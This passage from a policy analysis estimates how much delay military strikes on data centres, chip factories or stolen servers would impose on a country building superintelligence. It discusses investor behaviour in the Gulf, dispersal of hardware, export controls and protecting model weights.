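The result depends most on how fast AI methods improve. In the model, AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, so the hardware needed for superintelligence falls quickly as the goal gets near. If progress were faster still, a country could build superintelligence with the hardware that survived, and an attack would gain even less time. If AI did not speed up research, hardware would remain the main constraint for longer, and the same attack could delay superintelligence by well over three years. But superintelligence would then also be further away, and a government would have less reason to start a war over it.

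Timing creates a similar difficulty. Attacks on chip factories work best years before superintelligence could be built, when much of the necessary hardware has yet to be made. But at that stage there is little evidence that anyone is about to build it, and by the time the evidence is convincing, most of the hardware is already installed.

Another assumption in the model is that the country keeps building at the planned rate, whatever it costs. According to the model's documentation, private investors might be reluctant to pay for data centres that are being bombed, in which case the government would have to. Experience in the Gulf gives the assumption some support. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).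 Oracle is still opening data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but is reluctant to reveal all their locations (The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026)).

Other companies have been more cautious. OpenAI has not signed a lease for its planned share of a huge AI campus in the UAE, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The damage in the Gulf was also tiny compared with a 90 percent loss. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That is about $600 million a day, so the company could lose several sites and hardly slow its expansion elsewhere. Nobody knows whether investors would behave the same way if the attacks reached most of a country's data centres.

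How much time an attack buys also depends on how concentrated the hardware is. The forecast puts most future hardware in a fairly small number of very large sites, but countries that fear an attack can spread it out. The UAE is already considering dispersing its planned campus and using underground or blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. That would give an attacker more targets, but it would also make construction more expensive.

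Russia's position is closer to the slow-growth column of the table. A country that cannot freely buy advanced accelerators gets little new hardware, so each one it loses matters for years. Export controls and destruction therefore reinforce each other. Without some way to block replacements, destroying hardware gains little time against a rich country that is determined to continue.

Even a three-year delay might be less useful than it sounds. Governments would want to use the time to make AI safer or to negotiate, but a country that has just been bombed would probably move its project into hardened sites under military control and distrust any agreement the attacker proposed.

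### One stolen machine

If a state destroys a single stolen server, the time this buys depends on whether the holder can replace it. A thief who cannot afford another may have to stop running models. A better-funded holder would be delayed by the time it takes to find a seller, and would have to pay the black-market price, which is about $1.1 million in China for an eight-accelerator server.

Destroying stolen hardware does not keep the model weights from a thief who has already copied them, and whoever plans the attack usually cannot tell from outside whether the thief has done so. If the weights are still encrypted, the owner can delete the key instead, so destroying the machine would only stop the thief from using the accelerators.

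Force is more useful when an army captures a whole data centre. Tens of thousands of accelerators are much harder to replace than eight, especially for a country under export controls, and destroying them could deny the captors that computing capacity for years. Destruction would protect the model weights only if it happened before anyone copied them, and copying might take only minutes if the machines were still running.
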